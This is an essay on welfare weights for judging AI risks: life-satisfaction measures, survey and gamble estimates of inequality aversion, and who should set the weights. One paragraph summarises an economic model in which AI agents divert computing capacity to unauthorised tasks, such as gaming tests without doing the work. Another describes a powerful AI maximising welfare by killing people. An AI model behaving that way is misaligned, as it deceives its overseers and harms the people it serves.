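Suppose a small group uses AI to take permanent control of the government but leaves daily life much as it was. Citizens who scored their lives at 7 might still do so, and the WELLBY method would then record no loss. Scores might dip and recover as people got used to the new regime, even though they had regained none of their freedom. Some people might be afraid to answer honestly. Others might value choosing their government for reasons that have little to do with their own satisfaction.

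Economists have proposed broader measures. In *Beyond GDP?* (2016), Chad Jones and his Stanford colleague Peter Klenow convert health, leisure and inequality into equivalent consumption. They ask what share of American consumption would make a person living under American conditions as well off as a random person in another country. In a simple version, expected lifetime wellbeing is

e × (ū + ln c + v(ℓ) − σ²/2),

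where e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of leisure, and σ measures how unequally consumption is spread. The constant ū makes life better than death, as in Jones's growth models. The inequality term reflects η, which is 1 in this version, and includes no separate α.

The same method can compare one country before and after a change. Suppose AI raises average consumption by 20% but shortens life expectancy from 80 years to 78 and widens inequality, so that σ rises from 0.6 to 0.8. With ū at 6, starting consumption at 1 and leisure unchanged, lifetime wellbeing falls from 80 × 5.82 = 466 to 78 × 5.86 = 457. A 10% cut in everyone's consumption in the original society would have reduced it by the same amount. The shorter lives account for the whole loss, since the extra consumption slightly outweighs the wider inequality.

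Equivalent consumption suits an AI that changes incomes and lifespans, because analysts can derive the trade-offs from data economists already use. But it would show no effect from the political takeover, which leaves all four of its ingredients unchanged.

In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot compiled a long list of aspects of wellbeing and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that offered more of some aspects and less of others. They used the choices to estimate how much a small change in each aspect matters relative to the rest. Satisfaction and happiness had high weights, but so did family, health, security, personal values and freedom.

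An index built this way could reflect the harm from the takeover. If people's satisfaction falls by 2 points on a scale of 0 to 100 and their freedom by 30, and their choices show that a point of freedom matters half as much to them as a point of satisfaction, the combined loss is equivalent to 2 + 15 = 17 points of satisfaction. That is over eight times the fall in satisfaction alone.

The aspects overlap, so an index that lists both "freedom" and "freedom from abuse of power" may count one loss twice, and it ignores losses in any important aspect the list omits. The weights come from small changes, so they may not apply to a permanent loss of self-government, which is a very large one. The index also provides no way to compare one person's loss with another's.

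### Asking the public about α

Layard and Oparina (2026) put that last question to the public in *What is the public's social welfare function?* The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,068 British adults for them in August 2025. Respondents first scored their own life satisfaction and saw how the population had answered. They then rated the value of raising someone's satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. The survey fixed the value of moving someone from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents used a dial to give each higher step a value between 0 and 100.

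The last column below shows the value of a social welfare function with α = 0.48, Layard and Oparina's main estimate, if it also started at 100.

| Step | Median answer | Curve with α = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 100 (fixed) | 100 |
| 3 to 4 | 83 | 82 |
| 4 to 5 | 80 | 72 |
| 5 to 6 | 72 | 64 |
| 6 to 7 | 69 | 59 |
| 7 to 8 | 60 | 55 |
| 8 to 9 | 50 | 51 |
| 9 to 10 | 49 | 49 |

Layard and Oparina estimated α by assuming that the value of an extra point is proportional to U^(−α), where U is the person's starting score, and fitting this to the seven steps that respondents chose freely. Their estimate of 0.48 is close to one half, which corresponds to adding up the square roots of everyone's satisfaction. The curve fits the ends of the scale well but undervalues gains in the middle.

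The estimate depends on treating 0 as the bottom of the wellbeing scale. If U counted points above a neutral score of 1, the step from 2 to 3 would start at 1 and the step from 9 to 10 at 8. The same answers at the two ends would then imply an α of about 0.34 instead of 0.47. Analysts who use the survey should therefore apply its α only to scores measured from the same zero point.

#### Who the disaster hits

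With these weights, the total loss depends on how satisfied the 10 million victims were to begin with. In the table, each victim loses one point, and that loss has the same weight as the gain that would reverse it. The two money columns differ in which point is worth £13,000.

| Victims fall | Weight | Expected loss if a point between 7 and 8 is worth £13,000 | Expected loss if a point between 2 and 3 is worth £13,000 |
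|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 2 | 100 | £1,083 million | £650 million |
| From 5 to 4 | 80 | £867 million | £520 million |
| From 8 to 7 | 60 | £650 million | £390 million |
| From 10 to 9 | 49 | £531 million | £319 million |

In both columns, the disaster is about twice as bad if it hits the least satisfied group instead of the most satisfied. But the choice of unit can affect whether a rule passes. The £400 million rule that halves the risk passes in the first money column if the victims start at 3 or 5, but always fails in the second. The first column is the better choice if ordinary taxpayers pay for the rule, because most of them score around 7 or 8, and their costs are then in the same unit as the benefits.

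Layard and Oparina asked only about gains. People may think it worse to push someone from 3 down to 2 than to fail to lift someone from 2 to 3. If so, the table understates how bad the public thinks the disaster would be. The survey also left out the steps below 2, because few people report such low scores. Taking the square root of each score would make a fall from 1 to 0 count about three times as much as a fall from 3 to 2, but respondents were not asked about that step.

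### How firm is 0.48?

Many respondents struggled with the question. α was −0.10 among the 21% who said it made no sense at all and 0.61 among the 27% who said it made complete sense. Similarly, α was −0.09 among those who found the question very hard and 0.51 among those who found it very easy. People who struggled tended to give every step the same value.

Layard and Oparina conclude that 0.48 may understate the public's aversion to inequality. That is plausible if the flat answers came from people who gave up. But someone who believes that every point counts equally would also give flat answers, and might find the question odd for that reason. Leaving out those who struggled would also skew the sample toward people with more education, who found the question clearer.

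Including the fixed first step lowers α to 0.39, and using the mean answer instead of the median raises it to 0.62. The dial may also have influenced respondents. The first step was fixed at the maximum of 100, so no respondent could say that helping a happier person mattered more than helping someone at 2.

Layard and Oparina also found that respondents who scored their own lives at 10 had an α of 0.14, compared with 0.57 for those at 3 or 4. Self-interest could explain this difference, but it doesn't fit the income result. People in households on £60,000 or more were slightly more averse to inequality than those on less than £20,000. Adults under 35 had an α of 0.55, compared with 0.36 for those aged 55 and over.

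#### Answers from gambles

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, got a much higher estimate by asking a different question. They described five people's jobs, relationships and fitness to 300 British adults, who typically scored these lives at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. The respondents then took the role of a policymaker who could either give everyone the same life or choose a policy that would leave some people better off and others worse off. They knew the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose.

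Suppose a policymaker can either give everyone a life satisfaction of 6 or let a share p of people fall to 4 while the rest rise to 8. If the policymaker is indifferent between the two, the fall matters (1 − p)/p times as much as the rise. Cooper and colleagues started with half the population losing and reduced the share in stages, to as little as one in a million, until the respondent accepted the gamble. The typical respondent refused when one person in five would lose and accepted when one in ten would. This puts the ratio between 4 and 9, and they used a midpoint of 6.1. When respondents gambled only with their own life satisfaction, the typical ratio was 2.2.

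Averaging each respondent's choices that involved no deaths gives a median ratio of 4. This ratio applies again at each step up the scale, so the differences compound. The table compares the resulting values with those from Layard and Oparina's survey, after combining their one-point steps into pairs.

| Gain | Layard and Oparina | Cooper and colleagues, ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 4 | 100 | 100 |
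| From 4 to 6 | 83 | 25 |
| From 6 to 8 | 70 | 6 |
| From 8 to 10 | 54 | 2 |

Other ways of combining the respondents' answers give a last value of about 7 or 13. α would have to be roughly 1.8 to 3.5 to produce values between 2 and 13.

Part of this gap probably comes from loss aversion, since Cooper and colleagues' policies make some people worse off than they would otherwise be, while Layard and Oparina asked only about improvements. People also tend to overreact to small probabilities. To test the effect of this, Cooper and colleagues calculated the level of satisfaction that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual British distribution, whose average is 7.45. Their respondents' choices put this level between 5.69 and 6.99, depending on the type of gamble and how the answers are combined, which is 0.46 to 1.76 points below the average. A typical correction for small probabilities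 shrinks this difference to between 0.30 and 0.74 points. The correction is uncertain because researchers have not measured how people treat probabilities below 1%.

Applying the square-root rule to the scores of Layard and Oparina's respondents lowers their average of about 6.2 to an equal level of about 5.8. That reduction of 0.4 falls within Cooper and colleagues' corrected range, so the two studies' results may differ less on how much inequality lowers welfare overall than on the value of particular steps.

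Respondents were far more cautious when a policy could kill people. To raise most people's life satisfaction from 2 to 4, the typical respondent would accept the deaths of one person in a hundred, but not one in ten. Some would not accept even one in a million. Respondents' aversion to inequality had no detectable connection with their politics.

#### Evidence from income

Studies of income show a similar gap between methods. Some researchers ask whether it is worth taking money from a richer person when only part of it reaches a poorer one, which usually gives an inequality aversion of 0.1 to 0.5. Others ask people to choose between a richer but more unequal society and a poorer but more equal one, which gives values from 1 to over 3. A 2010 study by Jukka Pirttilä and Roope Uusitalo used both methods and found the same gap. In the test Freeman and Groom suggest for η, someone with an aversion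 of 0.3 would accept losing at most 19% of a transfer from one person to another with half the income.

The low results are hard to reconcile with the British government's income weights. Even a utilitarian applies η to income, so if η is 1.3, someone who doesn't care about inequality in itself should still score 1.3 on these questions. Respondents who score 0.3 must either think that the value of extra money falls far more slowly as income rises, or have some other reason to reject the transfers, such as a dislike of taking what people have earned.

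### Using weights that vary this much

The next table shows results for different values of α when the disaster lowers every victim's life satisfaction from 3 to 2. A point between 7 and 8 is again worth £13,000. These results use the fitted curve, so they differ slightly from those based directly on the survey's medians.

| Source of α | α | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard WELLBY method | 0 | £650 million |
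| Survey, all respondents | 0.48 | £1.1 billion |
| Survey, question made complete sense | 0.61 | £1.3 billion |
| Gambles, lowest estimate | 1.8 | £4.8 billion |
| Gambles, highest estimate | 3.5 | £33 billion |

The highest figure is about 50 times the lowest. A more precise estimate from either method would not close this gap, because the difference comes mainly from what the researchers asked. Layard and Oparina report a standard error of only 0.013 for their 0.48, but that measures how much the answer might change with a different sample of people, not with a different question.

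An analyst can still use the evidence by finding the value of α at which a decision changes. The £400 million rule that halves the risk passes for these victims once α exceeds about 0.2. Both studies and most groups within the survey support a higher value, so the analyst can justify the rule without choosing between the studies. If the rule cost £2 billion, α would have to be at least about 1.6, and only the gambles would support a value that high. The government would then have to decide which question best captures the public's values, and whether it should be bound by the median answer at all.

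## Who should choose the weights

Layard and Oparina think choosing welfare weights is an ethical question with no scientific answer, and that the median voter's view should settle it. Economists, budget officials, legislatures, AI companies and the people most exposed to a risk also have a claim to choose the weights, and most of them already set some in practice.

### Economists and budget officials

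Economists can explain what a choice of weights implies, such as how much waste in a transfer someone must accept if they choose a given η. They can also warn a government that adding income weights to a single VSL counts poverty twice.

Such checks can rule out contradictions, but many consistent sets of weights remain. In September 2026, the economist Justin Wolfers said in Platypus Economics that the word "should" takes the question of how society should share the gains from AI out of economics, and that "My PhD doesn't give me any additional authority in ethics." He was discussing AI's profits, but welfare weights raise the same kind of question. His point applies fully to α but only partly to η, because how quickly extra money stops improving a person's life is partly a matter of fact.

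Economists also make ethical choices inside their models that few readers notice. In the growth models, the acceptable risk of extinction depended heavily on where the economist set the point at which life is worth nothing. Public statements can also blur facts and values. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed a statement in July 2026 titled "We Must Act Now". Their signatures show that they want action, but not how much of that comes from their estimates of the risk and how much from the value they place on avoiding it.

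Even so, the public may prefer experts to the alternatives. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026), who works at IBM, cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set limits on AI. Democrats and independents trusted the government least, which Rose attributes to Republican control of Washington. But the survey asked about safeguards in general, and people who trust experts to test an AI system may not want them to decide how much a poor person's dollar should count.

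Budget officials can make every department use the same weights, and can publish them before anyone knows which projects they will favour. HM Treasury's η of 1.3 is an example. Without a common value, a transport department and an AI regulator could give the same household different weights. But these officials are unelected, and their rules can be short-lived. The American value of 1.4 lasted about 14 months before a new president ordered its withdrawal. If weights are optional, a department can also add them only when they help its case. A government could prevent this by making departments commit to using or omitting weights before they calculate the result.

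### Legislatures

Elected representatives have the strongest claim to the final decision. Weights affect which citizens gain and which lose, and voters can remove representatives whose choices they reject. Legislatures also control taxes and benefits, the main alternative way to help poor people, so they can consider the weights alongside those policies.

In practice, legislators rarely vote on a welfare weight. Economists can infer an η from the taxes that Britain's Parliament has passed, but Parliament never had to state that number, and the Treasury uses a different one.

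Legislators also have weak incentives to prevent catastrophes. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh explains that voters can easily see how a government responds to a crisis, but a government that prevents one has nothing dramatic to show for it. An individual voter also gains almost nothing from studying extinction risk, because one vote has so little influence. Leigh gives the example of Covid, when many rich countries lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020 despite warnings from several earlier outbreaks.

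This is a reason for legislatures to set general weights in advance instead of voting on each safety measure. A law fixing η would apply equally to popular and unpopular projects, make the legislature responsible for its value, and be harder for a new government to reverse than an official circular.

### Asking citizens

The median is politically appealing because, if each citizen has a preferred α and likes other values less the further they are from it, the median preferred value beats any alternative in a majority vote. Layard and Oparina chose their statistical method partly for this reason, so their estimate of 0.48 already depends on a view about who should decide. The mean, which gives people with extreme views more influence, is higher. Layard and Oparina found no significant differences between the nations of the United Kingdom, which supports using one set of weights for the whole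 country.

The median works less well when citizens must settle several weights at once. Suppose an AI rule passes only if poor people's dollars get extra weight and foreign lives count. Anna supports both ideas, Ben only the first and Carla only the second. Each idea has a two-to-one majority, so a government that followed the majority on each would pass the rule. But the rule would fail under both Ben's weights and Carla's.

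Survey answers also need checking, because many respondents struggled with the question and a different method gave a much higher α. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and discuss it before deciding, could partly solve this problem. Economists could show members what their answers imply, and members could then revise them.

The European Union has tried this kind of process on related subjects. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, about 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 member states met for three sessions and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. AI was among their topics. The Commission said the proposals would inform its work, but it doesn't have to adopt them.

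A panel that small can misrepresent the public by chance. If 46% of EU citizens supported a proposal, a purely random panel of 150 would have a majority in favor about one time in seven. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI tools can overcome the limits of panels with tens or hundreds of members, and cites a British consultation before the 2023 AI Safety Summit that processed input from over 100,000 people. But people usually choose whether to answer a consultation, and a large group of volunteers can be less representative than a small random sample. Sorting 100,000 comments into themes also doesn't give anyone a chance to hear evidence and reconsider.

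Assemblies are also too slow to approve each decision about a new AI system. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies set limits in advance, within which officials can act quickly in an emergency, and later review whether the officials acted legitimately. Weights can be set in advance in this way. An assembly could propose a range for η and α, economists could check it for contradictions, and a legislature could vote on it before anyone has to decide about a particular AI system.

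### The people most exposed

People who have suffered a harm may know things about it that others have to imagine. For example, Anglian Water's estimates of the harm from sewage flooding were higher when they came from people who had been flooded. Exposed people can also object when others put a low value on their lives, as India's environment minister did over the 1995 draft climate report.

It is often unclear who is most exposed to harm from AI. Extinction threatens everyone, while job losses or an AI-assisted pandemic would hit some groups harder. Delaying AI also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a cure. If each exposed group could set the weights, a patient with a year to live and a healthy 20-year-old would probably choose very different ones. Their experience is good evidence about how bad each harm is, but someone still has to choose between their claims.

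### When AI companies decide by default

AI companies know their systems better than outsiders do, and can stop a training run or withdraw a product long before a legislature could pass a law. But they usually make these decisions without public scrutiny. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) uses press reports about Meta's internal guidelines to argue that small groups inside companies often set the rules for how AI behaves.

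In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models and promised to give independent evaluators access similar to employees'. Within hours, OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise about evaluators. Landemore (2026), writing with Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, objects in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that the companies would engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds. The essay's account of the pledges mentions no calculation of who would gain or lose from a slower pace.

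A risk threshold implies a judgement about welfare, even if that judgement is never published. Suppose a company will release any system with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. At $10 million per life, a risk of that size is an expected loss of $3.4 trillion to Americans. The threshold makes sense only if the system's benefits are at least that large, or if the company values other people's lives less than American agencies do.

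#### Private gains and shared risks

Company owners can gain from launching a dangerous AI system even if a catastrophe would kill them too. Suppose a company has a million shareholders, each with a VSL of $27 million, like the rich people in the earlier two-group example. Its new AI system would be worth $50 billion to them and another $100 billion to American customers, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. The risk costs Americans as a whole $340 billion, more than twice the total benefit. The shareholders bear $2.7 billion of that cost, less than 1%, so they still gain from the launch.

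Companies can also be too cautious, since they ignore benefits to their customers as well as losses to strangers. If the system above had earned the shareholders only $2 billion, they would have rejected it even if the national loss had been a tenth as large and their own risk had stayed the same.

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (November 2026), Bank for International Settlements economist Pinter models the gap between private and social interests. Firms in the model give computing capacity to AI agents, which use some of it for unauthorised tasks, such as getting high scores on tests without doing the intended work. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income becomes. Each firm's owner allows for the possible loss of income but treats its probability as fixed, because one firm has almost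 no effect on it.

When all firms add capacity, three things happen that no single owner takes into account:

- Wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and leads agents to divert more capacity.
- The higher risk of disaster lowers the profits that firms expect to keep, which weakens the agents' reason to do useful work.
- The disaster itself becomes more likely.

In Pinter's numerical example, the market installs 1 unit of AI capacity, while the best amount for society is about 0.86. At the market's level, adding a little more capacity uses up 0.200 units of welfare per unit added and gives society only 0.141. The social planner has the same preferences as the households that own the firms, so the difference between the two amounts doesn't come from a dispute about ethics.

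These figures illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate how much the real economy overinvests. A two-sector version can reverse the result. If device makers add AI capacity, software becomes scarce and its price rises, which can draw software agents back to useful work. Total diversion may then fall, and the market may invest too little in devices. A regulator therefore needs to know how each sector affects the others before it taxes AI capacity.

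#### A few people with unusual preferences

Company leaders may also differ from the public in how much risk they want to take. Growiec and Prettner worry that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will decide for everyone, and they think these leaders' public appearances and careers suggest exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. This is weak evidence about individuals, but if Growiec and Prettner are right, it matters a great deal, because in their model a decision-maker with an η of 1 accepts a far higher chance of extinction than one with an η of 1.5.

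Competition adds to the problem because the company most willing to launch can act alone. If ten companies each had an independent 10% chance of launching a system that the other nine considered too dangerous, the chance that at least one would launch would be about 65%.

Landemore and Tang are more hopeful. They compare the race to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but each player can settle for a smaller, certain reward alone. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two companies, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A company should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. Credible outside checks could give it that confidence.

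The comparison assumes that no leader would rather win the race than share the slowdown. If one leader assigns a value of 12 to racing while the rival slows down, racing is best for that leader whatever the rival does, and outside checks can't change this. Whether the race is a stag hunt therefore depends partly on the leaders' values.

An AI might eventually apply the weights itself, and even one that tried to help people would use weights that some of them reject. Growiec and Prettner describe what could happen if a very powerful AI tried to maximise human welfare under different definitions. Maximising total wellbeing could lead it to create a huge population whose lives are barely worth living. Maximising average wellbeing could lead it to keep the population small, perhaps by killing people. Maximising the wellbeing of the worst-off person would lead it to redistribute until everyone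 had the same.

### People without a vote

Foreigners would share the risk of extinction but can't vote in the countries that develop the most advanced AI. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, see a global assembly as a way to include foreigners' views, though the one then being set up was starting with climate change. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make public deliberation part of international AI governance, also wants local assemblies to inform decisions. A global assembly of 1,000 people chosen in proportion to population would have only about 40 American members. The United States would probably not let it set binding limits on American companies, but the assembly's answers could still show how far national weights differ from those of the people affected.

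Children can't vote either, and most have more years to lose than adults. Leaving them out may change the preferred date for launching superintelligence only modestly. Suppose the median voter has 35 years left and the median person, children included, has 42. If the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by 10% a year, the median voter would wait 8.3 years and the median person 9.8 in Bostrom's model without discounting. The difference would be larger for a policy whose harms arrive after most voters have died.

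Future people present a harder problem. Leigh notes in the Australian Treasury lecture that they can't vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue, so their interests count only through the values of people alive now. When officials express those values as a discount rate, the results can be strange. Leigh says a rate of 5% a year makes Christopher Columbus worth more than all 8 billion people alive today.

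If future people had seats in proportion to their numbers, and 8 trillion of them might live, everyone alive today would together have about one vote in a thousand. On a strictly person-affecting view, future people would have no seats, because nobody is harmed by never existing. Any number in between is itself a welfare weight, which living people have to choose. Shulman and Thornley leave the choice to citizens' willingness to pay.

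### Acting without agreement

A government may have to act before people agree on the weights. It can start by reporting the results for several weights and the weight at which the conclusion changes.

Suppose a fifth of a country's people consume $150,000 a year and the rest $30,000, with VSLs of $27 million and $5.4 million as before. A rule that delays an AI system would cost each rich person $4,000, mostly in lost profits, and each poor person $400. If the rule lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000, that reduction is worth $2,700 to a rich person and $540 to a poor one. On balance, each rich person loses $1,300 and each poor person gains $140.

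Averaged over the whole population, the rich lose $260 per head and the poor gain $112, so the rule fails without weights. With weights, a poor person's dollar counts 5^η times as much as a rich person's, because the rich consume five times as much. The verdict changes when

112 × 5^η = 260, or η = ln(260/112) / ln 5 = 0.52.

The table repeats this for different reductions in risk. Hendren's estimates of the cost of redistribution imply an η close to 0.25, and Britain uses an η of 1 for discounting and 1.3 for income weights.

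| Cut in risk, per 10,000 | No weights | η = 0.25 | η = 1 | η = 1.3 | η at which the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | None |
| 0.8 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | 1.66 |
| 0.9 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes | 0.52 |
| 1.1 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | 0.18 |
| 1.2 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | None |

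An η of 1 and an η of 1.3 give the same verdict in every row, so people who disagree about which to use don't need to settle that dispute. In the first row, rich and poor both lose, so the rule fails whatever η is. In the middle rows, whether to use weights at all matters more than which η to choose. A small change in the estimated effect on risk can matter as much as a large change in η, so better evidence about the rule might resolve more disagreement than further argument about ethics.

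Testing many weights can't correct a flaw elsewhere in a model. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) examines a simulation that compares a central planner with markets. The simulation scores eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality and rights violations, under many randomly chosen sets of weights. The planner won under every set, but the simulation fixed the planner's rights violations at zero, so no weight on rights could count against it.

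#### Averaging and bargaining

Another approach is to give each moral view a probability of being right and average their results, but this requires a common unit, which is hard to find. Suppose an official is assessing the rule that cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000 and thinks that no weights and an η of 1.3 are equally likely to be right. Without weights, the rule produces a loss of $148 per head. With weights, it produces a gain of $172 if the unit is a dollar to someone with average consumption, so the average is a gain of $12 and the rule passes. If the unit is a dollar to a poor person, the same weighted gain is only $80, so the average is a loss of $34 and the rule fails.

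If an official weighs moral views by how likely each is to be right, a view with enormous stakes can dominate. Suppose one view counts a thousand future people for every living person. Even a 1% chance that it is right adds ten times as much value as all the living people together. The official could avoid this by giving each view the same range between its best and worst options. With only two options, however, that amounts to a vote between the views and ignores how much is at stake under each.

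Bargaining doesn't require a common unit, because supporters of each view judge a deal by their own standards. For example, people who care most about extinction might get a longer delay, while people who care most about poverty decide who pays for it. Both groups can then prefer the package to separate votes on each issue.

The result of bargaining depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail. If companies can launch whenever they like, someone who wants an immediate launch has no reason to accept a delay without getting something in return. If a launch needs permission, the people who want to wait have the stronger position. The rules in place before bargaining starts therefore favour some weights over others. Foreigners and future people may have no place in the talks, and would then depend on someone else choosing to bargain for them.
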